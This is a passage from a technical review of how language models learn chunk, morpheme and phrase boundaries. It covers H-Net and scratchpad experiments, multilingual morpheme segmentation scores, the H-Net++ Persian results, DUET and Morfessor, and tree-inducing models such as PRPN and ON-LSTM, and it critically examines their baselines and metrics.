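| Vemula and Krishnamurthy | 3 million | 18 languages, mostly news | – | – | Mostly at spaces |

The weight of the ratio loss, which enforces the compression target, accounts for some of the difference in chunk length. With the original weight of 0.03, Neitemeier and colleagues got chunks of 3.95 bytes for a target of 5, so they raised the weight to 1.0 to get the length they wanted. At the lower weight, the detectors in all three studies of billion-parameter models placed at least a quarter more boundaries than the target. Even with the same target and weight, 680-million-parameter models produced chunks of 4.8 bytes for Hwang and colleagues and 5.58 bytes for the Fujitsu researchers.

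Neitemeier and colleagues changed the data, the loss weight and the number of encoder layers together, so their experiments can't separate the effects of these changes on whether an H-Net marks spaces or first letters. Enrichment rose from 1.19 to 1.998 in their larger H-Net, but that model also had more encoder layers and a different target.

The Fujitsu example with "checking" and "model" suggests that the training schedule matters too. The H-Net with a fixed target split both words, but a second version, whose target rose from 5 to 6.5 during training, kept them whole. The two versions scored 0.766 and 0.760 bits per byte. Their average chunk lengths were almost the same, 4.35 and 4.37 bytes, so the number of boundaries can't explain why they divided the words differently. However, one example sentence isn't enough to show that the second version generally divides words better.

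Vemula and Krishnamurthy report much longer chunks, averaging 17 to 18.5 characters in languages with non-Latin scripts. They suggest that H-Net either tends to form long phrases or has trouble finding boundaries in these scripts. But they also report about five chunks per word for H-Net in languages such as Tamil. Together, these figures would mean words of at least 85 characters, so the two measurements probably use different units or different texts. Their models were hundreds of times smaller than the others and were trained on little data, roughly the equivalent of 250,000 English sentences per language.

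The groups disagree on whether H-Net's boundaries are better than even spacing. Compared with even spacing, H-Net's boundaries lowered bits per byte by 0.219 in Neitemeier and colleagues' experiments and by 0.025 in Hwang and colleagues', but raised it by 0.010 in Dauncey and Wattenhofer's. A likely reason for the increase is that Dauncey and Wattenhofer used Transformer layers in the encoder and decoder, which also made H-Net predict worse when Hwang and colleagues tried them. Their result is therefore weak evidence against H-Net's way of training the detector.

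### Separating computation from boundaries

At a boundary, a model normally runs its backbone and creates a chunk that it can refer back to later in the text. *Scratchpad Patching* (Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues, 2026) separates these functions. Its models can also run the backbone in the middle of a chunk, whenever the encoder's entropy for the next byte passes a threshold. The result, called a scratchpad, helps predict the next few bytes, but the model can't refer back to it in later chunks.

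They trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 400 billion bytes of natural language, code and mathematics. These are the average accuracies on eight multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Boundaries | Bytes per chunk | Without scratchpads | With scratchpads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 bytes | 4.0 | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| Every 8 bytes | 8.0 | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Every 16 bytes | 16.0 | 48.0% | 54.2% |
| Spacelike rule | 6.3 | 54.5% | 56.2% |
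| Entropy rule | 6.4 | 53.2% | 55.3% |
| H-Net's detector | 4.8 | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Scratchpads narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods from 7.4 points to 2.4. With scratchpads, cutting every four bytes did as well as cutting at spaces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the main problem with simple boundaries may be too little computation in the right places, and that where the chunks are cut matters less.

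Scratchpads also increase training computation by 41 to 74% in four of these models. When Zheng and colleagues compared models with equal training computation, those with scratchpads still predicted as well as or better than those without for fixed, spacelike and entropy boundaries, but worse for H-Net. They trained each model only once, and their version of H-Net uses the original detector's general approach but not the original encoder and decoder.

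Word boundaries are still relevant in this experiment, because entropy is often high at the start of a word, so many scratchpads probably appear there. But the experiment suggests that a model can benefit from extra computation at word starts without storing each word as a chunk.

### Linguistic units or useful computation?

Hwang and colleagues interpret H-Net's chunks mainly as units of meaning, while Neitemeier and colleagues interpret boundaries as a way to direct computation. These readings are compatible in ordinary prose, where the next hard-to-predict point is often the start of a new word. Neitemeier and colleagues also expect good chunks to line up with words and parts of words, and Hwang and colleagues note that H-Net can spend more computation on some bytes than others.

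To support the semantic reading, Hwang and colleagues compared H-Net with a byte-level mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each byte. H-Net predicted text much better with the same computation and a similar number of parameters, which they attribute to it selecting parameters in a more meaningful way. But chunks don't have to be meaningful to help. In their main experiment, an ordinary byte-level Transformer scored 0.859 bits per byte, a model with a boundary every six bytes scored 0.780, and H-Net with one level of chunking scored 0.755. The model with fixed boundaries, which ignore the content of the text, therefore achieved about three quarters of H-Net's improvement over the ordinary Transformer.

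The computation reading explains more of the unusual cases, such as the skipped licence and the repeated digits. It fits less well when a byte is hard to predict for a reason that extra computation can't fix. In "1C2D1C3F2D", a test string from Neitemeier and colleagues, each number determines the letter after it, but nothing determines the next number. H-Net and SOMBRERO both run the backbone before the numbers anyway.

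Entropy rules can also make the opposite mistake and skip values that must be computed. *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026) examines why this happens when the rules can place only a few boundaries. If a model assigns all its probability to the ten digits, its entropy is at most 3.3 bits, even if finding the right digit takes a calculation. Many word starts may have higher entropy. Surprisal and entropy are therefore only rough guides to where computation is useful.

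The tendency to place boundaries near word starts comes largely from the language. It appears with both H-Net's detector and score-function training, in models of very different sizes, although the detector isn't given word boundaries in either method. But it requires a suitable target compression rate, since it almost disappeared in the model with a boundary at every second byte.

The number of boundaries, their exact position relative to the space, and many of the cuts inside words depend much more on the settings. In the Fujitsu H-Net, for example, the chunks are so short that at least 27% of the boundaries can't be at word starts. A division such as ch|ecking may therefore reflect the need to put extra boundaries somewhere. Even a division between two morphemes is weak evidence of morphological knowledge unless such divisions occur more often than they would if the extra boundaries were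 placed by chance.

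## Words and morphemes across languages

English is a limited test of whether a model can find morphemes. Many English words have only one, and spaces mark most of the boundaries between morphemes in running text. Words in Turkish, Tamil and Hungarian often contain several morphemes, so a model has many more unmarked boundaries to find. Differences in script and spelling rules also affect what a model learns and how researchers score it.

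### Two kinds of model in 18 languages

For each of 18 languages, Vemula and Krishnamurthy trained a segmental language model, which sums over the permitted divisions of each word, and an H-Net, both from scratch. Nine of the languages are agglutinative, including Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Hungarian. Six are fusional, including Hindi, Russian and Persian. English, Swedish and Hebrew form a third group.

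The researchers tried to give every model the same amount of content. Starting from 250,000 English sentences, they scaled each corpus by the number of bytes the language needs for content that takes one byte in English. The Tamil corpus was therefore 2.73 times as large as the English one in bytes, although it had only 4.2 million words, compared with 6.2 million in English. Most of the text was news.

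The models were tiny. The segmental model had 2.1 million parameters and three layers, and the H-Net had 3 million parameters and a backbone of two layers. For the final comparison, Vemula and Krishnamurthy used the version of each model that predicted held-out text best, so gold boundaries did not influence the choice. These are some of their approximate F1 scores for the segmental model on MorphScore, which marks the edges of the stem inside each test word:

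| Language | Group | Test words | Segmental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Fusional | 1,301 | 0.65 |
| Hebrew | Third group | 4,641 | 0.63 |
| English | Third group | 3,688 | 0.5 |
| Tamil | Agglutinative | 1,179 | 0.3 |
| Telugu | Agglutinative | 8,092 | 0.26 |

H-Net scored below 0.1 in every language. The segmental model generally did better than byte-pair encoding, and it did best of all the methods in Malayalam and Turkish. The Malayalam result is uncertain because it is based on only 131 words. In many other languages, the segmental model did worse than the unigram tokenizer or Morfessor.

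A score of 0.26 is close to what guessing would achieve. If a word has eight characters and one gold boundary, cutting between every pair of adjacent characters scores 2/8, or 0.25. If English words average six bytes with their spaces, Telugu words in the training text average about seven characters, and words with endings are probably longer. The Hindi model clearly learned something about where stems end, but the Telugu model may have learned very little.

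### A Tamil word that gets worse

The Tamil word "vakuttu" ("having divided") has the gold division vaku|ttu. Vemula and Krishnamurthy show how the segmental model divided it at five points in training:

| Stage | Division | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | vak\|uttu | 0 |
| Second and third | vaku\|ttu | 1 |
| Last two | va\|kutt\|u | 0 |

They conclude that the model's divisions came to match morphemes less closely because other divisions helped it predict Tamil. The overall Tamil score also rose and then fell during training, so this word isn't an isolated case. Of the six Tamil words they show, four were divided perfectly at some earlier stage but not at the end.

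The early success may have been partly luck. The word has seven Unicode characters, so the five-character cap allows only four ways to split it into two pieces, as with "reaping", and one of them is correct.

Many of the later errors depend on how computers store Tamil. They store the letter "tu" as a consonant character followed by a vowel sign, and the model can cut between the two. It does this in va|kutt|u and in "vasittu" ("having lived"), where it first produces the correct vasi|ttu and later vasi|tt|u. Tamil writers don't regard the vowel sign as a separate letter. Forbidding cuts inside letters would correct "vasittu", but "vakuttu" would still have a wrong cut after "va".

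The five-character cap also affects Hindi, where it can help. The gold division of "kāryakartāoṁ" ("workers") is kāryakartā|oṁ, but the model settled on kārya|kartā|oṁ by step 800. Vemula and Krishnamurthy correctly say that this captures the word's core units of meaning, since "kārya" means "work" and "kartā" means "doer". However, "kāryakartā" has ten Unicode characters. Once the model had separated the ending, it could only divide the rest into two permitted pieces by splitting it after the fifth character, which happens to be the boundary between "kārya" and "kartā". The cap also made a perfect score impossible, because the gold stem is too long to be one piece.

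### What H-Net's low scores mean

Vemula and Krishnamurthy interpret H-Net's scores as a sign that it favours processing bytes efficiently over matching morphemes. But their measurements don't show whether H-Net cuts these words too rarely or too often.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the conflict mentioned earlier between chunks of 17 to 18.5 characters and about five chunks per word. If English averages six bytes per word, the corpus sizes imply about 24 bytes per Tamil word, or eight characters and a space. At five chunks per word, each chunk would be about one and a half characters long.

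The difference may come from how they calculated the averages. Their appendix describes token length as a property of the vocabulary but tokens per word as a property of running text. An average over the vocabulary counts a long, rare token as much as a short one that occurs thousands of times, so it can be much higher than an average over running text.

The way programs display bytes could also explain it. Python prints each byte of a Tamil letter as four characters, such as "\xe0", so a chunk of 4.5 bytes would look 18 characters long. This would fit the Tamil figures well, but Vemula and Krishnamurthy don't say how they counted characters.

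Their appendix also does not explain how they converted H-Net's byte positions into boundaries between characters, a choice that can affect the score. Suppose H-Net makes an average of 4.25 cuts in an eight-character Tamil word with one gold boundary. The expected F1 is about 0.23 if the cuts fall at random between characters, but about 0.07 if they fall at random between bytes, because most then land inside characters. A score below 0.1 could therefore result from frequent cuts made without regard to character boundaries.

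H-Net's score is also compatible with almost no cuts inside words, since H-Net mostly cuts at whitespace. If Vemula and Krishnamurthy excluded words that H-Net left whole, as *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* did, the score describes only the words H-Net cut. If they counted uncut words as failures, a detector that found every space and no other boundaries would score 0.

The comparison with the segmental model is also uneven. The segmental model receives the word boundaries and places all its cuts inside words, while H-Net has to use some of its limited number of boundaries for the spaces. The appendix gives the weight of H-Net's compression penalty, 1.0, but not the penalty's target. A fairer test would give both models the same words and the same number of cuts inside them.

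### Lower perplexity without better task results

Vemula and Krishnamurthy also tested whether the segmental model's pieces are useful to other models. They cut a larger corpus at the segmental model's boundaries and trained ordinary tokenizers that could not merge across the cuts. They then trained BERT models with 12 million parameters, which learn by predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides. They did not include H-Net in this test.

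The segmental cuts greatly lowered perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per token. These are averages over three kinds of tokenizer:

| Language | Ordinary tokenizers | With segmental cuts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 9.84 | 3.81 |
| Telugu | 9.92 | 2.92 |
| Hindi | 7.23 | 3.96 |

Vemula and Krishnamurthy call this an improvement in language modelling. However, perplexity per token depends on how many tokens the text is split into. In the earlier example of "farmers", the same 14 bits give a perplexity of 2⁷ = 128 over two tokens but 2² = 4 over seven letters, although the prediction is equally good. For this kind of reason, Poelman and colleagues warn against comparing perplexities across tokenizers and test texts.

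The segmental cuts limit every token to five characters, so they probably increased the number of tokens. In an ordinary left-to-right model, the improvement in the table would disappear if the number of tokens rose by a factor of about 1.7 in English, 2.1 in Telugu and 1.4 in Hindi.

Another problem is that shorter tokens make hidden-token prediction easier, whether or not they are morphemes. If "reaping" is split into reap|ing, a model predicting a hidden "ing" can still see "reap", whereas hiding "reaping" as a single token removes the whole word.

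The segmental cuts did not generally improve task scores. Vemula and Krishnamurthy trained the models further on sentiment analysis, part-of-speech tagging, name recognition and grammatical parsing, in three languages and with three tokenizers. This gives 36 comparisons between a tokenizer with the cuts and the same tokenizer without them. The cuts raised the score in 13, lowered it in 22 and left it unchanged in one. Two versions with the cuts did get the best score of any method, one on Telugu part-of-speech tagging and the other on Hindi name recognition. Cutting the text with Morfessor instead raised 21 of the 36 scores.

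The clearest example of misleadingly low perplexity is SaGe, a tokenizer that favours pieces found in few different contexts. In Hindi, its perplexity was nearly perfect, at almost 1, but its parsing score was 70.1, compared with 88.2 for byte-pair encoding.

*Morpheus*, the study of a Turkish tokenizer that learned its boundaries from Morfessor, avoids the problem by using bits per character. Its tokens matched morphemes better than byte-level byte-pair encoding did, but a language model trained on them with equal computation did worse, at 1.451 bits per character against 1.411 for byte-pair encoding. An earlier version reported an advantage for the morpheme-like tokens. The revised version withdraws that claim because the advantage came from preprocessing that removed punctuation from the text used with those tokens.

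### Do agglutinative languages behave differently?

Vemula and Krishnamurthy conclude that the segmental model matches morphemes better in fusional languages and Hebrew than in agglutinative languages. The low Tamil and Telugu scores support this conclusion, but MorphScore also scores the two groups differently, because it counts everything after the stem as one suffix.

Most of the model's apparent failure on the Hungarian word "megtörténhetésének" ("of the possibility of it happening"), for example, comes from the scoring. The model's final segmentation was meg|törté|n|het|és|ének. MorphScore has only one gold boundary, before "ének", so four of the five cuts count as errors and F1 is 0.33. A fuller analysis would be meg|történ|het|és|é|nek, with a prefix, a stem and four suffixes. Against that standard, four of the model's five cuts are correct, it misses one boundary, and F1 is 0.8.

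Poelman and colleagues provide a broader comparison. They tested a separate unigram tokenizer for each language against full morpheme divisions and, where possible, against the original MorphScore words, which have only one marked boundary. These are the F1 scores:

| Language | Group | All boundaries | MorphScore boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | Agglutinative | 0.563 | 0.493 |
| Turkish | Agglutinative | 0.469 | 0.313 |
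| English | Fusional | 0.402 | 0.317 |
| Spanish | Fusional | 0.328 | 0.414 |

Turkish ranks above Spanish on the test with full divisions and below it on MorphScore. The tests differ in their word lists as well as in the number of boundaries they mark, so that number may not explain the whole change. Because the ranking depends on the test, it can't establish a difference between types of language.

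Scores also vary widely within each group. On full divisions, Portuguese, a fusional language, scored 0.160, while Swedish, which Poelman and colleagues also class as fusional, scored 0.434. Finnish, an agglutinative language, scored 0.251, less than half the Hungarian score. Group membership also depends on the study, since Vemula and Krishnamurthy put English and Swedish in a group with Hebrew instead.

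Some of the differences follow script more closely than grammar. In Vemula and Krishnamurthy's results, the segmental models for English, Hungarian and Indonesian used between 14,000 and 15,500 distinct pieces, while those for Tamil and Hindi used fewer. Hungarian and Indonesian are agglutinative like Tamil, but they use the Latin alphabet like English. The researchers suggest that the models tend to use a small set of flexible morphemes in non-Latin scripts. The five-character cap may be a simpler explanation, since vowel signs count toward it in Tamil and Hindi, leaving room for fewer consonants.

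Like Arabic, Hebrew forms many words by changing the vowels inside a root, and Vemula and Krishnamurthy say that the model identifies this structure early in training. MorphScore can't test that claim, because it covers only prefixes and suffixes. All six Hebrew words in their examples test an ending. One is "idealim" ("ideals"), with the gold division ideal|im, which is structured like an English plural. The Hebrew score of 0.63 is therefore evidence about common endings, not about roots and vowel patterns.

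The origin of the Hebrew words is also unclear. Arnett and colleagues say that filtering left too few usable Hebrew words for the 70-language MorphScore, but Vemula and Krishnamurthy list 4,641. For Mongolian, Vemula and Krishnamurthy list no MorphScore words, only 16,221 from MorphyNet, a database of word structure. Poelman and colleagues left the Mongolian part of MorphyNet out of their tests because its labels looked questionable.

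### H-Net++ and Persian

H-Net++, a 2025 model for Persian, has much higher published scores. It adds attention between chunks and a summary of the whole document to H-Net's general design, and its main version has 252 million parameters. Its developers compared it with three other byte-level models on 2,000 sentences in which people had marked the morphemes:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
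| Fixed chunks (MegaByte) | 0.354 | 0.278 | 0.312 |
| Plain byte-level model (ByT5) | 0.487 | 0.562 | 0.523 |
| Plain H-Net | 0.712 | 0.658 | 0.684 |
| H-Net++ | 0.763 | 0.715 | 0.738 |

The abstract says that the chunks match Persian morphology "without explicit supervision", but the training loss includes a term that rewards agreement with a morpheme analyser built on hand-written rules. The detector therefore receives human linguistic knowledge, even though it never trains on the hand-marked sentences.

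The developers tried weights between 0 and 1 for this term and chose 0.1. The segmentation comparison doesn't include an H-Net++ trained with a weight of 0, so we can't tell how much of H-Net++'s score comes from the analyser. The plain H-Net's score of 0.684 doesn't let us work this out either. If that model was trained without the analyser, H-Net++'s extra 0.054 of F1 could come from the analyser instead of the new architecture. If it was trained with the analyser, its score isn't unsupervised.

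The boundary detector also has access to more text than H-Net's. It is a bidirectional recurrent network, which reads a sequence from both ends, so a boundary at one byte can depend on the bytes after it. This is reasonable for finding morphemes, since linguists and programs such as Morfessor also use the whole word. But in a model that predicts the next byte, a boundary can contain information about later bytes, as a tokenizer's cuts can, and make the predictions look better than they are. Unless the developers cut off the detector's input at the current byte, neither its boundaries nor the model's reported bits per byte are comparable with those of a left-to-right H-Net.

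The comparison has no random or cut-everywhere baseline. Fixed chunks don't depend on the text, however, so their precision of 0.354 roughly estimates the share of positions that are gold boundaries. By the guessing formula, marking every position would then score 0.52. Plain H-Net would close 34% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and H-Net++ would close 45%. But the published chunk lengths for H-Net++ average about seven bytes, so boundaries are probably rarer if every byte counts as a position, and marking every position would then score only about 0.26.

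Persian spelling also makes some morpheme boundaries easier to detect. Writers often put an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, between the parts of a word, for example before the plural ending "-hā". It occurs in 89% of the training documents, and the developers report that 45% of its uses are in compounds, 29% in verb forms and 15% before plural endings. A detector can find these boundaries by recognising that one character, just as it can find English word boundaries by recognising a space.

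The developers' examples are consistent with this shortcut. H-Net++ correctly divides "dānesh-gāh" ("university"), where the hyphen appears to stand for the invisible character. But it incorrectly divides "āzmāyeshgāh" ("laboratory") as "āzmāye|shgāh", although this word also ends in "-gāh" ("place"). The developers also blame some errors in Arabic loanwords on the lack of this character.

Tests on other languages suggest that the detector depends heavily on the script. Without further training, it scored 0.682 on Dari, the variety of Persian spoken in Afghanistan, but only 0.453 on Tajik, a variety written in Cyrillic. It scored 0.389 on Turkish, an unrelated language. Dari and Tajik are both grammatically similar to the Persian the detector was trained on, so a detector that had learned Persian morphology independently of spelling should have done better on Tajik.

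### Why the two Persian results differ so much

Persian is also one of the 18 languages in the study by Vemula and Krishnamurthy, where H-Net scored below 0.1. The plain H-Net in the H-Net++ experiments scored 0.684 on the same language. Several differences between the tests could each account for a large part of this gap:

| | Vemula and Krishnamurthy | H-Net++ experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 7.2 million words | 1.4 billion tokens |
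| Test material | 11,859 words | 2,000 sentences |
| Gold boundaries | Edges of the stem | All morphemes |
| Help from an analyser | None | In H-Net++, unclear for plain H-Net |

The use of sentences may matter most. The developers' examples mark boundaries between words as well as within them, as in ketab|hā|ye|man ("my books"), so the boundaries between words may count towards F1. If words average two morphemes, about half of all boundaries are between words. A detector that found every space but no other boundary would then have a precision of 1, a recall of about 1/2 and an F1 of about 0.67, almost the same as plain H-Net's score. On MorphScore, the same detector would score 0 or have no words to score.

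The invisible character could cause another mismatch. When a word contains this character, MorphScore includes it in the suffix, so a detector that cuts just after it would miss the gold boundary by one position, even though it had found the right place.

Both results can therefore be accurate. H-Net may find spaces and visible or invisible separators in Persian while finding few of the boundaries that the spelling leaves unmarked. The published scores don't test this directly. Some of the H-Net++ tests damaged the invisible characters, but the reported effect is on task accuracy, not on boundary F1.

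### Programs built to find morphemes

Morfessor and similar programs have the sole purpose of dividing words into morphemes, so they show what is possible without labels. *DUET*, from November 2026, introduces one designed for languages with very little data. It works from a list of distinct words:

1. It measures entropy from both ends of each word and takes the peaks as possible boundaries.
2. It looks for sets of stems and affixes that occur in every combination. If "walks", "walked", "talks" and "talked" are all in the list, then "walk" and "talk" form such a set with "-s" and "-ed".
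3. It scores each division by how many bits it saves when the program stores morphemes once and reuses them.
4. It compares the result with a more cautious scoring method, which usually prevails unless the first division has several more morphemes.

In the small Swahili example earlier, the first scoring method wrongly divides "nini" ("what") into ni|ni, because "ni-" is a common prefix and reusing it saves 12.7 bits. The cautious method keeps the word whole, and its result is chosen. For "ninasoma" ("I am reading"), the first method finds three more morphemes than the cautious one, which is enough for its division to be chosen.

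*DUET* reports these averages for five languages, including Lezgi from the Caucasus and Uspanteko from Guatemala. Boundary F1 covers only words with more than one morpheme, and the last column covers all test words:

| Method | Boundary F1 | Words divided exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Never cut | 0 | 43.7% |
| Cut everywhere | 0.312 | 0.4% |
| Byte-pair encoding | 0.430 | 15.7% |
| MorphAGram | 0.548 | 33.7% |
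| Morfessor | 0.597 | 46.0% |
| DUET | 0.601 | 50.2% |

MorphAGram learns a probabilistic grammar of prefixes, stems and suffixes. DUET and Morfessor have nearly the same boundary F1, and each closes about 42% of the gap between cutting everywhere and a perfect score. DUET segments more whole words correctly because it makes fewer unnecessary cuts. Leaving every word undivided gets nearly as many words right as Morfessor does, since 44% of the test words have only one morpheme.

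These programs can also do badly. On samples of up to 5,000 words from nine larger languages, DUET averaged 0.302 and Morfessor 0.293 on boundary F1. In English they scored only 0.232 and 0.152. With 8 to 128 sentences of text, DUET's boundary F1 fell to 0.282, while byte-pair encoding scored 0.328. A random sample of English words often contains "walked" without "walks" or "talked", so it lacks the evidence these methods use.

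H-Net++ scored 0.738 on Persian, higher than any average in the table, but this doesn't show that it is a better segmenter. It had about 1.4 billion tokens of training text, a rule-based analyser and a spelling system that marks many boundaries, whereas the largest word list for the five languages had 6,668 entries. Comparing the methods would require running Morfessor or DUET on the same Persian sentences.

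Segmental models have had mixed results when compared with Morfessor on the same test. Morfessor did better in many of the 18 languages and in the English test of Meyer's 2026 models, but worse in Turkish, Malayalam and the four Nguni languages of South Africa.

*Morpheus* trains a neural boundary detector on labels from Morfessor, with some corrections from a list of known roots. The detector scored 0.61 on MorphScore in Turkish, against 0.35 to 0.44 for common tokenizers, but it produced 30% more tokens than byte-level byte-pair encoding. A detector can therefore learn many morpheme boundaries when it is trained on labels for them.

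The dedicated programs differ from language models mainly in their training objectives. The objectives of DUET and Morfessor directly favor using the same piece in many words, which is close to how linguists identify a morpheme. H-Net is trained to predict the next byte with limited computation, and nothing in its loss requires the "-ed" in "walked" and the "-ed" in "talked" to become the same chunk. Segmental models are in between, because they can lower their loss by reusing frequent strings from a stored list, but those strings need not be morphemes.

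## Phrases and sentences

Phrases are a harder test than words because one phrase can contain another. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) gives the example "some trees grow branches leftwards", where the phrase "grow branches" is part of the longer phrase "grow branches leftwards". A detector that makes one yes-or-no decision at each gap between words can mark off either phrase, but not both.

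English spelling does little to mark where phrases begin and end. A space separates each word from the next whether or not a phrase ends there, and no mark shows that "some trees" is a unit and "trees grow" is not. A detector that has learned to react to the space byte can therefore find words but not phrases.

### From boundary strengths to a tree

A model can represent nesting if it gives each gap a strength instead of a yes or no. These are invented strengths for the example:

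| Gap | some / trees | trees / grow | grow / branches | branches / leftwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A program turns them into a tree by cutting at the strongest gap and then repeating this inside each part:

1. The strongest gap is 4, which gives (some trees) (grow branches leftwards).
2. In the second part, the strongest gap is 3, which gives (grow branches) (leftwards).
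3. Each remaining pair has only one gap, so the result is ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)).

A threshold would produce only a flat division of the sentence, without the tree's nesting. A threshold of 3.5 gives "some trees | grow branches leftwards", and a threshold of 2.5 gives "some trees | grow branches | leftwards". The two-level H-Net, which Hwang and colleagues hoped would respond to the edges of phrases as well as words, produces two such divisions.

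Any set of strengths, even a random one, produces a complete tree, so scores mean little without a baseline. Researchers usually compare the trees with the Penn Treebank, a set of newspaper articles in which linguists marked the phrases. They compute unit F1 for phrases, reported here out of 100, and ignore single words and the whole sentence.

The most important baseline is the right-branching tree, which joins each word to everything after it, as in (some (trees (grow (branches leftwards)))). Only one of the three scored phrases in this tree, "grow branches leftwards", is correct, so its F1 is 33. Right-branching trees do better on sentences like "she wants (to (go (to (the shop))))", which are common in English.

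### Two language models that build trees

*Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN), an early language model that used boundary strengths to predict words. The model computes the strength of the gap before each word from that word and a few earlier ones. Each word can then attend to earlier words only as far back as the nearest one with a stronger gap before it. In the example, the gap before "leftwards" has a strength of 3, so "leftwards" can attend past "branches" (2) but only as far back as "grow" (4). It therefore uses the other words of its phrase and ignores "some trees".

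The limit is a set of weights between 0 and 1, so training can use errors in word prediction to adjust the strengths. The limit also improves prediction slightly. Replacing it with ordinary attention raised perplexity per word from 62.0 to 64.4.

Shen, Lin and colleagues tested PRPN's trees on 7,422 sentences of up to ten words, without punctuation. PRPN had an F1 of 70.0, compared with 61.7 for right-branching trees and 34.7 for random ones. The highest possible score was 88.1, because PRPN always divides a phrase into two parts, while the linguists' trees sometimes divide one into more.

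*Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) built the same idea into an LSTM. The model, ON-LSTM, arranges its memory units in a fixed order and can erase a unit only if it also erases the units before it. Early units therefore hold short-lived information, and later ones hold information about longer stretches. The amount the model erases at each word serves as the boundary strength. If four units keep 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 of their contents, the model has erased the equivalent of 1.3 units. If they keep 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it has erased 2.6, which indicates the end of a larger phrase.

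These are average F1 scores, mostly from the ON-LSTM experiments:

| Trees | Up to 10 words | All lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.7 | 18.4 |
| Right-branching | 56.6 | 39.8 |
| PRPN | 70.5 | 37.4 |
| ON-LSTM, first layer | 35.2 | 20.0 |
| ON-LSTM, second layer | 65.1 | 47.7 |
| ON-LSTM, third layer | 54.0 | 36.6 |

On sentences of all lengths, only the second layer of ON-LSTM beats the right-branching baseline, and choosing that layer requires gold trees. Shen, Tan and colleagues suggest that the other layers are too close to the input and the output to learn abstract structure. When Shi and colleagues made every choice by prediction loss rather than by labels, ON-LSTM scored 39.0, about the same as right-branching trees.

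Both models were much better at finding some types of phrases than others. PRPN found 64% of noun phrases but only 24% of prepositional phrases, such as "until dark". Random trees found 22% of noun phrases and 16% of prepositional phrases.

### A replication, and a baseline that moved

Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018), in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, found that the original PRPN experiments had used the test sentences for tuning and, without their labels, for training. When they reran the developers' code on only the training part of the treebank, PRPN still averaged 70.5 on short sentences over five runs. But the short sentences come from the whole treebank, so PRPN had trained on some of them. A smaller version trained on different text scored 67.5, so PRPN can do well on short sentences it has not seen. Stopping training when prediction was best gave better trees (70.5)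 than stopping when agreement with the gold trees was best (66.1).

Htut and colleagues called PRPN the first clear success for neural networks that learn trees without labels. For full-length sentences, though, that claim depends on their right-branching baseline, which scores only 16.5. In the ON-LSTM experiments, the same baseline scores 39.8, above PRPN's 37.4.

Punctuation probably explains the difference. In "some trees grow branches leftwards.", the full stop belongs to the sentence as a whole, but every phrase in a right-branching tree runs to the end and so includes it. Keeping the full stop lowers the baseline's F1 on this sentence from 33 to 0. Htut and colleagues' score for random trees, 21.3, also matches one from an earlier study that kept punctuation, so they may have taken their baselines from that study.

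*Weakly Supervised Reasoning by Neuro-Symbolic Approaches* (2023) reports the same effect on a different set of sentences. Once the researchers removed the punctuation, right-branching trees did better than every learned parser, including PRPN. So a parser can seem to have learned grammar when the baseline it is compared with scores poorly because it mishandles the full stop.

However, *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019) reports that PRPN and ON-LSTM parse well even when trained on text without punctuation. Their best runs scored 47.9 and 50.0, against 39.5 for right-branching trees. But the researchers tuned both models for parsing and acknowledge that their results on this treebank are arguably not fully unsupervised.

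### A parsing rule that favours English

PRPN and ON-LSTM build trees slightly differently from the method described above. They assign the strength of each gap to the word after it, and when they cut before a word, they also separate that word from everything that follows it. With the strengths in the example, cutting before "grow" gives ((some trees) (grow (branches leftwards))). The phrase "branches leftwards" is wrong, which lowers F1 from 100 to 67.

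Dyer and colleagues proved that no set of strengths can produce the correct tree for this sentence under that rule. The rule can produce 13 of the 14 possible trees for a five-word sentence, but the share shrinks as sentences get longer. For ten words, it can produce 2,327 of 4,862.

The rule is also biased towards right-branching trees. With random strengths, it is twice as likely to group the last few words of a sentence as the first few. This bias helps in English, but not by much on its own. In a simulation with full-length sentences, trees that the rule built from random strengths scored 19.9, compared with 18.3 for trees drawn uniformly from all possible trees.

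In the more damaging experiment, Dyer and colleagues used an ordinary LSTM, which has no mechanism for trees. They added up how much it forgot at each word and applied the same rule. The LSTM scored 47.0 on full-length sentences, compared with 47.7 for ON-LSTM, and 60.1 on short ones, compared with 65.1. ON-LSTM's special design therefore contributed little to its score on full-length sentences.

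Mirroring the rule, so that the word at the cut goes into the left part, lowered the LSTM's score from 47.0 to 33.8. Part of that drop is probably unrelated to branching, because the mirrored rule moves every cut one word to the right. It would produce (some trees grow) (branches leftwards) even if the LSTM had correctly forgotten most at "grow".

Scoring the gaps between words and cutting only at those gaps, as in the first example, removes the problem. Each PRPN strength already describes a pair of neighbouring words, so PRPN's developers could have done this. Dyer and colleagues saw no obvious way to do the same with ordinary networks.

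Chinese offers a way to check how much the bias matters, because right-branching trees do poorly there. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) gives these F1 scores:

| Trees | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.0 | 17.4 |
| Right-branching | 34.8 | 20.6 |
| PRPN, default settings | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| PRPN, tuned | 41.2 | 36.1 |

With its default settings, PRPN is slightly worse than the right-branching baseline in English but 12 points better in Chinese. A preference for right-branching trees can't explain the Chinese result, so PRPN must have learned something about phrases from the text.

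The same experiments test whether phrases make words easier to predict. The researchers trained a model to generate each sentence together with its tree, using different kinds of tree. Perplexity per word in English was 88.7 with linguists' trees, 93.3 with right-branching trees, 100.9 with left-branching trees and 113.2 with random ones. Every tree divides each phrase in two, so a sentence has the same number of phrases whichever kind is used, and the differences in perplexity come from where the phrases are.

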